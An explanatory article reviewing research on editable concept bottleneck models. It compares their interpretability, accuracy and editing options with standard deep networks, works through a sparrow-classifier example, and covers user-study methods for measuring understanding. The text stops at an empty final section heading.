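# Does an editable concept-based model make AI more interpretable than a standard deep neural network for end users?

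## What is a concept-based model, and how does it differ from a standard deep network?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that computes its answer from features people have names for, which researchers call concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat", then computes the species from those scores. The most studied design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a neural network in which everything that reaches the answer has to pass through the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and usual form, but the idea was older. In 2009 researchers were already building face recognisers and animal classifiers on human-chosen attributes, though networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon beat them on accuracy. Interest in the idea has since revived quickly.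 Of the more than 100 CBM papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and over 80% deal only with images.

An ordinary network that grades an X-ray as "severe arthritis" gives the radiologist only that grade. A CBM also gives her scores for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, the terms she would have used to grade the X-ray herself. If she thinks a score is wrong, she can overwrite it and have the model recompute the grade, which is called an intervention. The radiologist is an end user, someone who uses a model's output for their own task, as opposed to a developer who builds the model.

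### Inside a standard deep network

A standard deep network turns an input into an answer through a long series of layers. For a photograph, the input is a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The last layer gives one score per possible answer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones on a large set of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the answers stop improving.

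Training a standard deep network penalises only wrong final answers, so the inner values can settle into any arrangement that produces right ones. One unit may respond to a mixture of plumage, foliage and lighting, while the stripes on a bird's chest may affect hundreds of units that also respond to other things. Features have no fixed position either, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A user who printed every inner value for a photograph would get many thousands of unlabelled numbers.

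Koh and colleagues tested how well concepts can be recovered from a standard network after training. They took networks trained only to identify birds or to grade knee X-rays and fitted linear probes, simple models that predict one concept from a weighted sum of the network's inner values. On birds, the probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, against 3% for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on the same concepts. On knees, the correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the best probe and 0.84 for the CBMs. A standard network therefore contains much of the concept information, but it doesn't keep each concept in a separate place. Even a perfect probe would show only that a concept can be read from the network, not that the network's answer depends on it. It would also be unclear which inner values to change in order to alter that concept alone.

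### The bottleneck

A CBM consists of two functions. The concept encoder, g, turns the input x into k scores, one for each concept. The label predictor, f, turns those k scores into the answer y. The whole model is

y = f(g(x)),

and f has no other access to x. Converting a standard network takes little work: the developer resizes one of its layers to k units and adds a term to the training that penalises each unit for departing from the label of its concept. The encoder is nearly always a large deep network. The label predictor is most often a single linear layer, so that the answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

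The design assumes that once the concept scores are known, the input adds no useful information about the answer. This assumption fails if the list of concepts is too short or badly chosen. The model then either loses information and makes more mistakes, or encodes the missing information in concept scores whose names don't describe it, which researchers call leakage. Some developers add unnamed units alongside the concepts to recover accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that part of the prediction then no longer depends on named concepts.

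### A worked example

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. It scores each of six concepts between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The label predictor multiplies every score by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The model predicts Savannah if the total is positive and Le Conte's if it is negative. The example below uses the same scheme with three of the six concepts and invented scores and weights.

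| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution (score × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | −0.4 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| White throat | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | −1.3 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts the total into a probability. For a total of −1.3, it gives 1 / (1 + 3.67), or 0.21. The model therefore assigns a 21% probability to Savannah sparrow and predicts Le Conte's.

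Suppose the bird is a Savannah sparrow with a clearly striped chest. The first row of the table then shows one error, which is that the concept encoder leaned towards "no stripes". That concept has the largest weight, and it lowered the total by 0.8 when it should have raised it. A standard deep network might well give the same 21% for the same photograph, but it would not provide a row where the user could find this kind of error.

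The contributions in the table depend on the scale used to score concepts. Many CBMs score concepts from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1. Converting the sparrow model to that scale changes the scores to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, doubles the weights to +4, +1 and −3, and adds a constant of −1 to the sum. The total is still −1.3, and the model gives the same answer for every possible photograph. But the striped chest now contributes +1.2, which a user reading down the column would take as evidence for Savannah. Bogani and colleagues chose the −1 to +1 scale so that the absence of a feature could count as evidence in its own right. Knab and colleagues note that on the 0-to-1 scale, a score near zero can mean weak evidence, a firm "no" or no information at all, and that most CBMs cannot tell these apart.

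### Training, and what the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Developers can train the two functions in different ways, and Koh and colleagues compared three. In independent training, the concept encoder learns to predict the human concept labels from the input, and the label predictor separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two meet only when the model goes into use, at which point the label predictor has to work with scores that are less clean than those it was trained on. Sequential training removes that mismatch. The encoder comes first, and the label predictor then trains on the encoder's actual scores, mistakes included. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising

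loss on the answer + λ × (sum of the losses on the concepts).

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As it shrinks towards zero, the model becomes a standard deep network, whose middle layer can hold anything. As it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Joint training lets the encoder adjust the concepts to help predict the answer, which improves accuracy but also causes leakage. Knab and colleagues rate independent training as the safest choice when users will correct concepts, though it requires concept labels for both halves of the model.

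The 2020 comparison used two tasks. The first was to name the species in 11,788 bird photographs from the CUB collection, with 200 species and 112 concepts. The second was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale (0 to 3) in 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: root-mean-square error in grade |
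|---|---|---|
| Standard deep network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| CBM, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| CBM, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| CBM, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

Koh and colleagues called the CBMs competitive. That is fair for the knee task, where the bottleneck did not increase error and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the bird task, it is fair only for joint training, since the other two versions made over a third more mistakes than the standard network. The knee models predicted the label with a small three-layer network, which is harder to read than a weighted sum, but a linear version did about as well before any corrections.

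Why a bottleneck should ever help is not obvious, since it only takes freedom away from the model. Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which concepts and answer are both noisy linear functions of an input with d dimensions. With unlimited data, the extra error of an independently trained CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

(A × k/d + C) / (A + C),

where A is the variance of the noise in the answer and C that of the noise in the concepts. With few concepts, a large input and clean concept labels the ratio is close to k/d, which can be tiny. With noisy concept labels it approaches 1 and the advantage is gone. Real networks are far from linear, so this is a hint about when concepts help and no more.

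The bottleneck also helped in a test designed to mislead the models. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds and the CBMs 48% to 50%, presumably because many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. The researchers called this a toy experiment and did not expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

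All of this is from 2020, and the networks were small by today's standards. But in 2026, Tapli and colleagues still list lower accuracy among the main problems of CBMs, now compared with a plain linear classifier on the same pretrained vision network.

### Where the concepts come from

Someone or something has to choose the model's concepts and supply examples of each. In the 2020 study, people did this. Radiologists had recorded the knee concepts during a large medical study, with only one reader per X-ray for most concepts. The researchers dropped eight of the 18 recorded concepts because they were so rare. For the birds, non-expert crowdworkers supplied the labels, one worker per label, and they could disagree about the same species, with one ticking "red belly" and another "rufous". Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species, then removed rare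 attributes, which cut the number of concepts from 312 to 112. The vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a sparrow photographed from behind still counts as having a striped chest. Most tasks have no human concept labels, and collecting them means either the expense of using experts or unreliable labels from non-experts.

Since about 2023, the common substitute has been a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text. A developer asks a language model for a list of features that would help to recognise each class, then has the vision-language model score every training image for every feature. One method represents the image and the phrase as points in a shared numerical space and uses their closeness as the score. Another asks the model directly whether the picture shows, for example, a striped chest. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic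 Explanations* (2026) estimates that labelling ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, would cost 370 US dollars if the model takes images in batches, and 9,250 dollars and months of running time if it takes them one by one.

The larger problem with machine-made labels is their quality. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the labels of three such models with human ones, using precision (the share of the machine's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). The best labeller reached 97% precision and 90% recall for bird features, but only 69% and 67% for celebrity faces. For computer-generated coloured shapes, the best reached 32% and 30%, probably because such pictures look unlike anything in the training data. The labellers were small models of their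 time, and the researchers acknowledged that bigger ones might do better. More worrying for users, the labelling errors barely showed in the final answers. On the face task, which was to predict the person's recorded gender, a CBM with machine-made labels scored 0.99 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 0.95 for one with human labels, even though the concepts of the machine-labelled CBM were much less accurate.

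A more recent audit, in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), had more favorable results for positive labels, with checkers judging 90.7% of a detector's positive labels to be visibly correct. Labels marking concepts as absent were less reliable, because the usual procedure checks only for concepts expected for the image's class and records all others as absent. In a sample of the unchecked concepts that the trained model scored highly, 72.9% were in the picture. Combining expert and machine labels may be a sensible compromise. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) had experts label a small part of the data, then used a statistical method to spread those labels to images that a vision-language model represents as similar. With expert labels on as little as 1% of the images, the concepts were more accurate than with machine labels alone.

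Developers can also look for concepts inside an existing network, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent the first one's internal values as combinations of a few recurring patterns from a large set. It needs no concept labels, but the patterns have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the images that activate each pattern and guess what they have in common. Developers also can't choose the concepts in advance, so the terms a clinician prefers may never appear. There are often hundreds or thousands of patterns, which is a lot to look through. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a way to shorten the list. The method starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the pattern that best accounts for the current mistakes, using an ordinary black-box classifier as a guide. On six image and two text datasets, it produced shorter lists than other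 label-free methods, with accuracy close to that of the black box.

### Only the second step is readable

Whatever the source of the concepts, a user can follow a CBM only from the concept scores onward. The sparrow table shows the full step from −0.4, +0.8 and +0.6 to "Le Conte's", but not how the model got −0.4 for the chest from the photograph. The concept encoder produced that number, and it is itself a deep network with the same unnamed inner values as any other. Knab and colleagues call this selective interpretability, meaning that the reasoning is open at the level of concepts while the feature extraction underneath stays complex.

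In practice, many of a concept-based model's errors come from the encoder, the half that remains opaque. When Bogani and colleagues gave their sparrow label predictor the true concept values for 59 test photographs, it classified all of them correctly. With the encoder's own scores, accuracy was 81.4%, so every mistake the model made on those photographs began in the encoder. The label predictor's task was easy, because the concept labels were assigned by species and the researchers had picked concepts on which the two species differ, which left only two fixed patterns to separate. The encoder detected a brown crown in only 30% of the birds labelled as having one, and nearly half of its "striped chest" detections were false. Users can catch errors like these by looking at the bird, if they can recognise the feature.

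In some CBMs, the readable step is largely illusory. Several recent designs use an encoder made of a pretrained vision network followed by one linear layer that yields the concept scores, and a second linear layer then predicts the label. Multiplying the two layers' weight tables together gives a single equivalent layer that predicts the label without the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, linear CBMs still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Such a model can still display "contributions" from its concepts, as the sparrow table does. Putting a non-linear function inside the encoder, as early CBMs did, prevents the two layers from reducing to one.

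The broader claim has still become standard. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, introduce these models as an improvement on standard deep networks because they give a rationale in human-understandable concepts. In testable form, the claim is that a person who sees the concepts, and perhaps changes them, better understands what the model is doing than a person who sees only a standard network's answer. The architecture makes that plausible, at least when the concepts are six visible features of a sparrow. Confirming it requires studies with people, and Bogani and colleagues describe the evidence that concept-based explanations work as very limited. Knab and colleagues found few user studies in the CBM literature, and those often tested whether the concept names meant something to people, which doesn't show whether anyone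 could use them to make a decision or find a fault in the model.

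## What can be edited in such a model, and who does the editing?

Papers on concept-based models use "editing" for changes that differ widely in scope. A user can correct one concept score for one photograph. Someone can change the weights in the label predictor, which affects every photograph from then on. A developer can also fix or delete part of the training data and update the whole model. These edits require different knowledge and access, and researchers have often tested them by having a computer make the edits.

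### Correcting one case

In the sparrow example, the encoder scored the striped chest at −0.4 although the stripes are clearly visible. A user who notices this can overwrite the score with +1, and the model then recalculates the sum.

| Concept | Score before | Score after | Weight | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | −0.4 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| White throat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
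| Warm-coloured eyebrow | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | | +1.5 |

A total of +1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82, so the answer changes from Le Conte's to Savannah. The user needed to recognize a striped chest but didn't need to know the species. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be most useful in tasks like this, where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer, and in high-stakes work such as medicine.

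The correction applies to only one photograph. The concept encoder's weights don't change, so it will probably miss the stripes on the next similar bird. The other two scores also stay the same, even if the shadow that hid the stripes affected them too. If the model also learns how concepts occur together, it can revise related scores once a user confirms the stripes. Earlier versions of this approach required retraining the whole model. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight way to add it to an already trained CBM.

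### When a computer makes the corrections

Koh and colleagues used a program rather than people to measure the benefit of interventions. The program, called an oracle because it always has the right value, replaced the model's score for a concept with the recorded value and recomputed the answer, then repeated this for further concepts. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The program corrected these concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate data. On the birds, it chose concepts at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question, and it took several to get a large gain. Each bird correction also covered a group of related concepts, so one query about wing colour set the values for red, black and every other colour together.

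The benefit of corrections depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The independently trained knee model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once all ten concepts had their true values, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model that put very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when the program replaced its scores with the true ones. Its label predictor had learned from scores that didn't match their concept names well, so a user could make an accurate correction and get a worse answer, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

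In the sequential and joint versions of the bird models, the label predictor used unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "present" or "absent". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they rebuilt the joint model to use probabilities, interventions worked better, but the error rate without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

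These results are for an editor who never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues called the bird figures optimistic for that reason, and because their labels treat all birds of a species as identical. Filling in the recorded values for a Savannah sparrow therefore gives the model a description of the right species, although the researchers limited corrections to parts of the bird visible in the picture. The knee test was closer to real use, since most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist. The researchers took the result as a hint that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but wrote that showing this would require careful studies with people.

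Even a large improvement after corrections isn't yet a reason to choose a CBM, which may have started out less accurate than the alternative. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore define the benefit as

gain = accuracy of the CBM after corrections − accuracy of a standard network.

By this measure, the independently trained bird model from 2020 starts 6.5 percentage points behind, and the first corrections only make up lost ground.

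Skirzyński and colleagues also object to the usual test data. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used the CUB bird photographs, where they think correcting a concept has no clear practical importance. They propose artificial data with a known rule linking concepts to answers, so that researchers can vary one condition at a time. One of their benchmarks asks for the type of a cartoon robot, given the shapes of its body parts. At some resolutions a model can detect the type of mouth but a person can't see it, so a user couldn't supply the correction that an oracle could.

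Their other benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are in order. One wrong score is then enough to reject a valid board. If the encoder errs on each concept independently with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

1 − (1 − ε)^27,

which comes to 24% for an error rate of only 1%. Corrections are worth most in a task like this, because fixing a single score can repair the answer. They should do less where the answer rests on many concepts that each carry little weight.

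The Sudoku benchmark also accounts for the user's time. The model declines to answer when its confidence is low, and a person then checks the few concepts most likely to resolve the uncertainty. The work saved is the share of boards the model handles, minus the average share of concepts a person had to check. If the checks raised the share of boards handled from 20% to 40%, at an average of two of the 27 concepts per board (about 7%), the work saved would rise from 20% to 33%. At ten checks per board, it would drop to 3%, and it would be better to leave the difficult boards entirely to a person.

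### Changing the model for every case

Correcting concept scores doesn't help much if the model relies on the wrong concepts. Suppose every keyboard in the training photographs had a cat beside it. The model may then give "cat" a large positive weight for the class "keyboard" and do badly on keyboards without cats, even if it detects cats accurately. The remedy is to reduce that weight.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) describes how to turn an already trained network into an editable concept-based model. The developer removes the network's final layer and finds, for each concept, a corresponding direction in the remaining internal values. An image's concept scores measure how far it lies along each direction, and a new linear layer learns to predict the answer from those scores. An editor can prune a concept from a class by setting its weight for that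 class to zero.

The researchers first pruned the misleading concept themselves, in ten scenarios where they knew which concept it was. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when they also scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing one. Fine-tuning the model instead raised it to 85.9%, but required images from the new setting.

The user study in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* then tested whether people could find the misleading concepts unaided. Its 30 volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers. In each of nine scenarios, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know which cue the researchers had planted, and they saw the results of their edits only after the last scenario. On average, they removed between three and four concepts per scenario, in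 34 seconds. All 30 improved the models' average accuracy across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario.

In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They largely confirmed that post-hoc CBMs keep the original network's accuracy and don't need labelled concept data, but couldn't reproduce the benefit of editing.

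| Edit | Accuracy, original study | Accuracy, reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Pruning by users | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Automatic pruning | 74.0% | 74.7% |

In the original study, pruning at random made the models slightly worse, so the gain of almost ten points came from the volunteers' choices. The automatic method did a little better than the volunteers, but it had an unfair advantage because at each step it removed whichever concept most improved accuracy on the test images. In the reproduction, the users' pruning lowered accuracy by almost nine points and was no better than random pruning. Pruning the known cue left accuracy practically unchanged at 86.4%.

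The results may differ because the models in the reproduction never depended much on the planted cue. They got 82.2% right before any edit, against 62.0% in the original. Consistent with this, the automatic method made the models worse even though it could use the test images to choose what to prune. But Midavaine and colleagues also reported missing details and missing code, so the cause remains uncertain. Pruning probably helps when a model depends heavily on a cue that the editor can recognise, and does harm otherwise. "Cat" looks equally wrong in a list of keyboard concepts whether or not the model depends heavily on it, so a user can't tell from the list whether removing it will help.

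Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, also found that removing concepts can reduce accuracy. They had six people remove suspicious concepts from image classifiers, then measured accuracy on the group of images each classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For post-hoc CBMs, this accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.9% on one dataset and from 25.8% to 13.9% on another, with large differences between editing sessions. For a different design, which uses patches of training images as its concepts, it rose by about 2.5 points on both datasets. The researchers suspect that the post-hoc CBMs had too few other concepts to rely on, since they had roughly 10 to 30 concepts and the other design had 100 to 200. Ordinary retraining after the removal tended to restore the shortcut through similar concepts. A bird classifier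 that had lost background concepts such as "lake" and "forest" began using "water" and "bamboo" instead.

Using the people's choices as information about the training data worked better. Enouen and Galhotra used the scores of the rejected concepts to identify which background each training image had. They then gave more weight to images that broke the usual pairing of bird and background, mixed unwanted backgrounds into some of the others, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose above its starting point in all four combinations of model and dataset, reaching 89.3% and 51.9% for the post-hoc CBMs. The editors' judgement was sound enough to be useful, but applying it required a developer with the training images.

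The effect of removing a concept also depends on the scale used to score concepts, which the user may never hear about. In the sparrow model before the correction, which scores concepts from −1 to +1, setting the weight of "striped chest" to zero removes its contribution of −0.8 and leaves a total of −0.5, or a 38% probability of Savannah. An equivalent model with scores from 0 to 1 makes the same prediction for every photograph before editing, but the same edit leaves it with a total of −2.5, or 8%. Setting the weight to zero treats the stripes as absent on the 0 to 1 scale, but as halfway between absent and present on the −1 to +1 scale.

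### Changing what the model learned from

Sometimes the problem is in the training data. A radiologist may have mislabelled bone spurs in a batch of X-rays, a case may turn out to be corrupt, or doctors may decide that a whole concept is irrelevant. Fixing the data and retraining the model can take hours. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the result of retraining without doing it.

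Their method relies on influence functions, a tool from statistics for working out how much a fitted model depends on particular pieces of data. Training ends, ideally, with the weights θ at the bottom of a valley, where any small change would increase the total error on the training data. Correcting some labels moves the bottom of the valley. The slope at the old position, together with the valley's curvature, gives an estimate of where the new bottom is:

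new θ ≈ old θ − H⁻¹ × (slope from the corrected labels − slope from the old labels).

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, which measures curvature. The same change moves the bottom of a steep valley less than the bottom of a shallow one. The estimate is good when the change is small and the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped. A deep network's error has a more complicated shape, and H would have a row and a column for every weight in the model, so Hu and colleagues replace it with an approximation that takes less computation.

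The method runs the calculation twice for a CBM, because changing the encoder also changes the scores that the label predictor receives. It updates the encoder first, runs the training data through it, and then adjusts the label predictor to the new scores. Deleting a concept is harder because it changes how many weights the model has, and the formula requires the old and new models to have the same number of weights. The method keeps a place for the deleted concept, holds its value at zero during the update, and removes the place afterwards.

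To test this, Hu and colleagues altered one concept label in 3% of the knee X-rays. The estimated model had an F1 score of 0.881, against 0.883 for a model retrained from scratch, and the update took 2.4 minutes instead of 298. For the bird photographs, the scores were 0.796 and 0.797, and the times were 39 seconds and 86 minutes. The researchers say updating takes 22–30% of the time needed for retraining, but the times they list come to less than 1%. Deleting a concept from the knee model also gave nearly the same score as retraining (0.840 against 0.845).

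They also removed 200 training photographs and ran a privacy test designed to detect whether a model was trained on a given image. The average score for the removed images fell from 0.064 to 0.052, close to the 0.049 for images never used in training. The accuracy tests show that the shortcut comes close to retraining, but their edits were random, not chosen to improve the model.

### Who can make which edit

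| Edit | What it affects | What the editor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a concept score | One case | The ability to recognise the concept in the input |
| Prune a concept or change its weight | Every case, for every user | A view on which concepts are relevant, and permission to alter a shared model |
| Correct or delete training data | Every case, for every user | The training data, the code and computing time |

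Only the first of these edits is clearly the end user's to make. A radiologist can overwrite a bone-spur score while she reads an X-ray. Deleting "bone spurs" from the model would take her no longer, but it would also change the grades of her colleagues' patients, and a hospital would presumably want someone to test the altered model first. The volunteers who pruned concepts in half a minute knew machine learning well, so their results are weak evidence of how a layperson would do. A doctor who finds a mistake in the training data can at most report it to a developer.

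Recommender systems are an exception, because a lasting edit to a personal profile changes only that person's results. In 2023, Mysore and colleagues presented LACE, a text recommender that describes each user by a list of readable concepts. According to *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024), LACE users select or deselect concepts in their profile, which directly changes the recommendations. The edit requires no technical knowledge, and users can judge the result from the new recommendations.

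Some newer recommenders replace the list of concepts with a profile written in ordinary sentences, but editing it may have much less effect than users expect. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model that predicts how a user will rate an item from such a profile. The profile accounted for almost half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mainly by raising or lowering all of a user's ratings together. The fit between an individual profile and an individual item accounted for only 4.1% of the variation when the model had just the items' titles, and 16.1% when it also had descriptions. A user who adds a love of crime stories to their profile could therefore see every rating change and still get much the same recommendations.

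Developers can design around the problem. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender in public use that infers a profile of each user but gives the user's own edits lasting priority. Randomised tests showed that the edits took effect through several parts of the system, including those that find and rank candidate items. The developers had to connect the profile to everything downstream, which was harder than making it editable.

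### Editing a standard network

Editing is not unique to concept-based models. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues have shown how to apply concept edits to an ordinary trained network. Liu describes their method in three steps in slides for a course on explainable AI. First, the developer trains a probe to predict the concepts from the network's inner values, which takes only a small set of concept-labelled examples. When a user changes a concept, the method searches for inner values that are close to the original ones but lead the probe to predict the new concept. The remaining layers then compute a new answer from those values.

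An edit of this kind can fail if the network doesn't use what the probe measures. Suppose a network has two inner values, 1 and 0, and the probe calculates the concept as their sum. A user wants to raise the concept from 1 to 3, and the smallest change that does this adds 1 to each value, giving 2 and 1. If the rest of the network uses only the difference between the two values, the answer stays the same, because that difference is 1 both before and after the edit.

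Similarly, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* reports that editing the recommender's inner values had little effect on its output. The experiment pushed those values towards a taste for crime titles until a probe's estimate of that taste rose from 6% to 100%. The average predicted rating of crime titles fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Laguna and colleagues measure how much correcting concepts improves a network's performance, which they call "intervenability", and fine-tune networks to increase it.

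Some models display concepts but respond little or not at all to edits. Koh and colleagues point out that changing a concept has no effect on the answer when a network predicts concepts and answers side by side, with neither feeding into the other. Hybrid models, which add a direct path from the input to the answer to recover accuracy, respond partially. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues pruned the known cue from a hybrid version of their models and rescaled the weights, accuracy rose by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the version without the extra path. In the hybrid, information about the cue could still reach the answer through the direct path.

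Anyone can trace what an edit does in a strict CBM with a linear label predictor, because the new concept score is multiplied by one known weight and added to a sum. After an edit to a standard network, the user sees only the new answer.

### Changing an answer and understanding it

Users can edit a model's concepts to learn what its predictions depend on. If a radiologist marks the joint space as normal and the predicted grade drops from severe to mild, she knows that the prediction depended on that score. Koh and colleagues count explanations of this kind among the main benefits of interventions. They also stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model and shows nothing about cause and effect in the patient. In their example, a model uses swelling to predict arthritis, so lowering the swelling score would lower the predicted grade even if reducing the patient's actual swelling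 did nothing for the arthritis. A user could easily mistake the lower grade for evidence that treating the swelling would help.

A model that benefits more from edits can also be harder to understand. On the knee X-rays, interventions improved accuracy more with the three-layer label predictor than with the linear one, which Koh and colleagues couldn't explain. A developer who cared only about accuracy after correction would have chosen the three-layer predictor, even though it is harder to interpret.

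A successful edit doesn't require much understanding of the model either. The volunteers who pruned "cat" from the keyboard class could rely on knowing that a cat isn't part of a keyboard. That was enough to improve the models in one study, but similar choices made them worse in another. Volunteers in both studies had no way to tell beforehand whether their edits would help.

Predicting the effect of an edit before making it is a stricter test, and a user can do this from the sparrow table. White throat has a weight of +0.5, so raising its score from +0.8 to +1 would add only 0.1 to the original total of −1.3, leaving the answer as Le Conte's. Correcting the striped chest score would add 2.8 and reverse the answer. Someone who changes scores until the species flips can reach the same answer without noticing how much either edit affects the total.

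## How do researchers measure whether people understand a model?

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they give people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the model, and score the result. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". By that definition, a model's interpretability depends partly on who is using it. They object that researchers have mostly judged interpretability by intuition, and propose three levels of evaluation.

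### Three levels of evaluation

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do the real job. For example, radiologists would grade X-rays with the arthritis model's help, and researchers would count the radiologists' mistakes. This directly tests whether the model does what its developers built it for, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones written by people, since a colleague's explanation might help just as much.

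In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the real task. The participants are often laypeople, which allows larger samples and tighter control over conditions such as time pressure. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a property of the model, such as how few concepts it uses, and assume that this property makes the model easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once studies with people have validated that type of model.

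The boundary between the first two levels isn't sharp. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports one study at each level. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a CBM's help. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a CBM suggesting moves. But even the doctors' task differed from clinical work. It was easier because every image showed one of only two conditions, but the doctors had just one photograph of each case and no patient history.

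### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is a standard test of simulatability. Participants see an input, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Their score is the share of predictions that match the output.

People can do well on this test just by knowing the subject. If a model identifies 80% of sparrows correctly, a birdwatcher who always names the right species will predict 80% of its answers without knowing anything about the model. Researchers can deal with this by separately scoring participants' predictions for the cases the model gets wrong, or by telling participants the true answer in advance.

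The score also depends on what participants can see. If they can see the sparrow table and its weights, they only have to add three numbers. Predicting the model's answer from the photograph alone is much harder, because they must also anticipate the concept encoder's mistakes.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and software turned their choices into scores for four types of scene, such as "bedroom". They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The model distinguished 365 scenes, but the researchers offered only four to keep the task manageable. They also left out every photograph for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, pointed to a different scene from the one the model predicted. This suited their aim of testing how people cope with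 longer lists of concepts, but it meant that participants never saw a case where the explanation misdescribed the model. A high score would therefore not be evidence that the explanations were faithful to the model.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, also describes a simpler version in which the participant says only whether raising one feature would raise or lower the prediction. In both versions, researchers count how often the participant is right. These tests can detect what forward simulation misses. In a study by Arora and colleagues that the survey cites, differences between explanations appeared only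 when people had to manipulate the input.

Asking participants to predict how an edit will change the model's output is probably the most relevant test for an editable concept bottleneck model. Researchers have to ask for the prediction before the edit, or remove the editing controls during the test, because participants could otherwise make the edit and see the answer.

People can also guess the answers to some questions without having learned anything about the model. Anyone who knows that bone spurs are a sign of arthritis can guess that adding them raises the predicted grade. Asking how large the effect will be, or whether it will change the model's answer, better tests what someone has learned about this model. Questions about concept edits test understanding of only the label predictor, so even a perfect score doesn't show that someone understands the rest of the model.

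### Catching the model's mistakes

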